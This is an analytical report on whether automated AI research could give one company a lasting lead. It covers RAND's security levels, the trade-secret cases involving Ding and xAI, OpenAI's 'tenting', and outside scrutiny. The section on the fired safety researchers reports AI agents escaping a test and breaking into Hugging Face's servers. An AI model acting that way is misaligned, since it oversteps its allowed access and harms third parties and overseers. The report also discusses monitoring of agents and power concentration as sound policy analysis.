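With a speed-up like the one METR measured, a company would gain less than six months on its rivals in a year, even if they had no automation. That is longer than American rivals usually take to beat a leading model, but shorter than the seven months for which o3 held the top score. Rivals do have automation, so the real gain should be smaller. Leaks and staff moves would shrink it further, as they do in Gan's model.

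The last row is more worrying. The rival has also automated its research and moves half as fast, yet after a year it is five years of ordinary progress behind. Nobody has measured speeds like these, but Lifland and colleagues think they could come soon. They calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They now put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

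How far one company could pull ahead of the rest in such a period depends on why its loop would be faster. A better starting model helps, but the leading American companies have usually been only a few months apart. More compute helps too, but a lead from compute isn't really a lead from secrets. A secret method for automating research would fit Apollo's argument best, but many people would have to know it. Hundreds of researchers at each company work with the agents every day, and would take what they had learned about using them to their next employer. Field and colleagues also heard that insiders leak milestones and that the industry likes to boast. In the OpenAI post, for example, the company volunteered how far its automation had gone.

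That would change if AI systems did nearly all the work, because the company could then share its methods with far fewer people, as Dean argued. The loop would still need experiments, and rivals with similar models might make the same discoveries a few months later, but in the last row of the table a few months is a very large lag.

### Signs that one company was pulling away

The clearest evidence would be the same measurement at two or more companies. We can infer little about Anthropic's lead from METR's 1.9 without matching figures for OpenAI and Google. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining OpenAI in 2026, but they were testing how well the company monitored its AI agents. If an evaluator with similar access found one company at 3 and the others at 1.4, and the difference lasted more than a few months, Apollo's argument would look much stronger.

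A large difference between companies would eventually show up in public scores. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If one company's score rose by 28 points a year while its rivals' rose by 14, it would be 7 points ahead after six months, more than the 5-point range of uncertainty around a typical score. Several consecutive models that each stayed ahead for longer than o3 did would also be evidence of a large difference. A company could delay this evidence by hiding its best models, but an evaluator could still compare its internal scores with those of the models it sells. If that gap widened, it would show that the company was holding more back.

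Another clue would be a company moving chips from customers to research, as it would if it believed its automated research was about to accelerate rapidly. It might then limit use or raise prices while demand was still growing. A chip shortage would look the same from outside, and outsiders would need the company's own records to distinguish the two. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. The split between research and customers would be more useful for spotting a runaway lead, but no leading company publishes it regularly.

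## Whether tighter security could preserve a lead

If automated research put one company far ahead, its rivals would try hard to find out how. Security can slow theft, reduce careless leaks and limit how much any one departing employee knows. This can matter a great deal, since Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union at least a year and a half on the atomic bomb. But security can't stop rivals from having the same idea themselves or hide what customers notice when they use a product.

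Tighter security can only partly prevent distillation. A company can close suspicious accounts and hide its model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, but it can't sell access to a model without giving people answers, which competitors can train on.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

A model's weights sit in one very large file, which a company can keep on a few well-guarded servers. RAND's 2024 five-level scheme for protecting weights keeps them off laptops from the second level up. Nobody can confine a method in this way, because the researchers who use it know how it works.

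RAND published a similar scheme for algorithmic insights in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong connection between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their study thought the core idea of the transformer could have leaked in a casual conversation at a party. A complicated training system is harder to steal because there is so much of it.

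Stolen weights give a thief one model that is useful immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A company with all three may well find the method without stealing it.

### RAND's five levels

Each security level should stop attackers with a certain amount of money, time and skill. A company picks a level based on how valuable a secret is and who might want it.

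| Level | Attackers it should stop | What they might spend on one operation | How the company separates its secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and several days | It doesn't |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 and several weeks | Teams informally share only what others need |
| 3 | Criminal groups, and disloyal employees | $1 million and several months | Named compartments, with access lists and records of what leaves |
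| 4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | $10 million and a year | A different encryption key for each compartment |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | $1 billion and several years | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

Disloyal employees have far less money than criminal groups, but they are already inside.

The last column describes compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets so that few people know more than a part of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the main principle for protecting insights. Their example is an imaginary company that has a secret recipe for training models with much less compute. A researcher there who chooses training data wants to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

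- **Level 1:** She opens the recipe and reads all of it.
- **Level 2:** Her manager asks the team that owns the recipe, and the team sends a summary.
- **Level 3:** Someone on that team writes a summary that leaves out the method, and the company records the transfer.
- **Level 4:** Two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a mark that identifies her.
- **Level 5:** She doesn't know who works on the recipe. An office passes on her question, two researchers write an answer, a security officer checks it, and someone delivers it by hand.

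At level 5, a spy who recruited an employee would learn almost nothing about the recipe, but the employee would also find it much harder to do her job.

Security levels 1 and 2 cost little, and many AI companies may already meet them. Level 3 resembles the security at defence contractors. Level 4 imposes strict rules on foreign travel, requires reviews of what employees publish, and allows remote work only from approved places. Level 5 bans remote work on the secrets, may require employees to live on site, and restricts the most sensitive methods to people whom one country's government has cleared or who have passed similar vetting. American companies would probably have to exclude many of their foreign researchers from their most important work.

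Companies might not manage all this without government help, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some of it to take years to prepare. Leads in AI have lasted months, so a company that waits until it has a decisive secret to start building isolated facilities will finish them too late. Even level 5 security could only "plausibly" be claimed to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

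The levels rest on expert judgement, not on tests at a real company. RAND held a workshop in May 2025 and consulted 20 experts, ten in person and ten in writing. The experts rated how feasible various attacks were and how well defences would work, and RAND then adjusted the levels where defences looked too weak or too strong. It also interviewed eight experts individually. Most of the 20 were security specialists. Only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the study is a better guide to which defences would protect secrets than to how much they would slow research.

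The experts agreed about the basics and about the importance of vetting and monitoring staff, but disagreed about the expensive measures. Both sides mostly accepted that strong security would be costly and that the threat was real, but they differed on whether the secrets were worth the cost of protecting them.

### What the courts have done

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The material covered the chips and software in Google's data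 centres, not methods for training models.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced him to a year less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, an investment firm called MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with it. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that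 Ding is appealing his conviction.

Chhabria described the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It is worrying that Ding could still take documents from one of the world's richest companies for almost a year. Prosecutors didn't charge him until March 2024, nearly two years after he began. RAND's third level should stop people like him. The prosecution punished him, but it came long after any rival could have used what he took.

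Companies have had less success suing competitors over trade secrets than prosecutors have had charging individuals. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes the order). xAI then filed a narrower complaint about one engineer, Xuechen Li, which Lin dismissed for good in June. xAI has appealed.

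Judge Lin held that asking a new employee to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Under earlier California decisions, according to Mondaq, a company that possesses a rival's secret without using it hasn't misappropriated it.

Proving that a rival used a stolen secret would be hard. The secrets that are hardest to infer from a product are also the hardest to trace after a theft. The law firm Beck Reed Riden, in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, expected proof of use to be one of the hardest questions if xAI's case had gone further.

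### People who leave

California has refused to enforce almost all non-compete agreements since 1872, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. These companies can sue a researcher who takes files, but they can't stop one from immediately joining a competitor. The researcher still has a duty not to pass on trade secrets, but in practice it is hard to separate a secret from the general skill a person has gained by working with it for years.

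Compartmentalization helps by reducing the number of people who could carry a method to a rival. If each person who knows a method has a 10% chance of moving to a rival in any year, the chance that none of them moves within a year is about 4% when 30 people know it and 59% when five do. Not every departure leaks a method, and people often leave in groups, but the calculation shows why it matters so much whether the number of people who understand a company's best methods is closer to Aschenbrenner's dozens or Dean's 1,000.

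A company also has to share a method with its engineers to benefit from it, and training a large model takes a lot of engineers. Five people can keep a method secret much better than 30 can, but they may be too few to make much use of it.

### OpenAI's tents

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI was developing projects under "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. The company had also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, disconnected some systems from outside networks, and begun vetting staff more carefully. RAND puts fingerprint scans and disconnected networks at level 4, but each level also requires everything in the levels below it, so a few level 4 measures don't amount to level 4 security.

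OpenAI began tightening its security in 2024 and sped up the effort after DeepSeek released R1, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI said it wasn't responding to a particular breach.

OpenAI had already used tenting for o1. According to SiliconANGLE, the company kept the project's code, data and conversations from other teams. DeepSeek still matched o1 within 130 days of its announcement, and there is no public evidence that it stole the method. This is about as direct a test as there is of whether compartmentalization alone can preserve a lead, although the method was simple and OpenAI had partly described it in public.

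One person told the Financial Times that under OpenAI's tenting system "you either had everything or nothing", and that the company later gave people access to only the parts they needed. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. It also mentions concern about xenophobia, because a large share of Silicon Valley's technical staff is of Asian descent and companies fear Chinese spying in particular.

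### When security costs more than it saves

A company that slows its own research to protect its secrets may shorten its lead. Gan's model gives a rough idea of when this happens. Its starting case assumes that the leader does research twice as fast as the follower, and that the follower closes a tenth of the gap each month by learning from the leader. Under these assumptions, the follower lags by five months.

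Security can reduce only what the follower learns through theft, leaks and staff moves. The follower also learns from products, publications and announcements. The table shows the eventual lag if security stops different shares of the follower's learning and slows the leader by different amounts.

| Share of the follower's learning that security stops | Leader not slowed | Leader slowed by 10% | Leader slowed by 20% |
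|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 months | 4.4 months | 3.8 months |
| A fifth | 6.3 months | 5.6 months | 4.7 months |
| Half | 10.0 months | 8.9 months | 7.5 months |

If security stops a fifth of what the follower learns, the leader loses ground overall once its research slows by more than about 17%. If security stops half, the leader loses ground only when its research slows by more than a third. Nobody has published measurements of the share stopped or the slowdown for an AI company. Against a close rival that works out most things for itself, the top row is probably the most realistic, and heavy security then only slows the leader down.

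Automated research makes the trade-off harder. An AI agent that can read all of a company's code may pass one team's secrets to another, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out about internal coding assistants. A company that strictly separates its teams' secrets would have to limit what its agents can see. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on agents for more and more of their research, so these limits could slow the work they most hope to speed up.

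### Outside scrutiny

Rules that stop employees from telling competitors about a model can also discourage them from telling anyone else. The clearest recent dispute is over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The researchers published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day.

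OpenAI says that an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", a breach of trust, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details.

The researchers deny misconduct. In Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also says the way OpenAI talked about the firings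 had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak".

Either OpenAI enforced an ordinary rule that any company with valuable secrets needs, or, if the researchers are right, it used that rule against people who were helping outsiders check its safety. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the evidence that would settle it is probably the information OpenAI considers sensitive. In either case, the firings could make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

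A company has options between keeping every secret and publishing everything. RAND's second security level, which costs little, includes both whistleblower protection and need-to-know sharing. Companies could also let evaluators see restricted information, as Anthropic in effect did when it showed METR evidence that METR couldn't publish. Readers of METR's report had to trust its judgement about that evidence. Giving evaluators access also increases the number of people who could leak.

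### For and against locking down

The main argument for much stronger security is that a protected lead gives the leader time to be careful. Aschenbrenner thought a company or country that was well ahead could slow down and deal with safety problems, while one whose secrets had just leaked would be in a desperate race. In Gan's model, with the same starting values, a leader that stopped improving its models would have about seven months before the follower caught up, or about 14 if security halved what the follower learned without slowing the leader.

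This is a good argument if a leader would use the time to make its AI safer. A company under pressure from investors might use the time to get further ahead. The leader also wouldn't have extra time over every rival. If OpenAI stopped for a year and Anthropic had worked out the same methods independently, Anthropic would take the lead.

Some secrets could also be worth keeping because they are dangerous, even if keeping them did nothing for the company's lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that cheap techniques for improving finished models could let small groups get dangerous abilities out of models that anyone can download. They take no position on whether better methods in general should spread, which they call highly contested.

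The strongest objection to tighter security is that it would concentrate power. Apollo worried that a company could become very powerful without anyone outside noticing. Strict compartments would add to the problem because employees, the people best placed to object, would know too little about what the company was doing. Government help with the top levels of security would give officials some oversight, but it would also give one government a close partnership with the company that had the best AI. That partnership could make it easier for the company to gain control of the government instead of fighting it, as in Kokotajlo's scenario.

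RAND's security level 3 looks like a reasonable minimum for a leading company. It would make thefts like Ding's much harder without cutting researchers off from the outside world. The case for levels 4 and 5 is much weaker while several companies are close together, because those levels would add expensive secrecy to protect discoveries that competitors are about to make anyway. That case would be stronger if one company's automated research produced methods that nobody else was close to finding. But the danger of unsupervised power would also be greatest then, so companies that want that much secrecy should accept much more inspection in return.

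### How much longer o1's lead could have lasted

Better security would probably have added very little to the 130 days between o1's announcement and R1's release. OpenAI had already announced the general method, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both seem to have worked out the rest for themselves. Blocking any use of OpenAI's outputs might have delayed DeepSeek somewhat, but R1-Zero didn't need to learn from o1's reasoning. DeepSeek was also still building V3 when OpenAI announced o1, and when V3 was ready probably affected R1's release date more than anything DeepSeek could have stolen.

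Security may have mattered far more to OpenAI during the ten months of secret work that Buck describes. If Anthropic or Google had learned the method early in 2024, either might have caught up quickly, as Anthropic reportedly did after the announcement, because both already had strong language models to train with it. A leak would have helped DeepSeek less, because DeepSeek hadn't yet built V3. So tenting could have protected up to ten months of OpenAI's lead over its closest rivals, although they may have been too busy with other ideas to use a leak.

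To delay copies of o1 for longer after its announcement, OpenAI would have had to say less publicly about how the model worked, which doesn't require tighter security.
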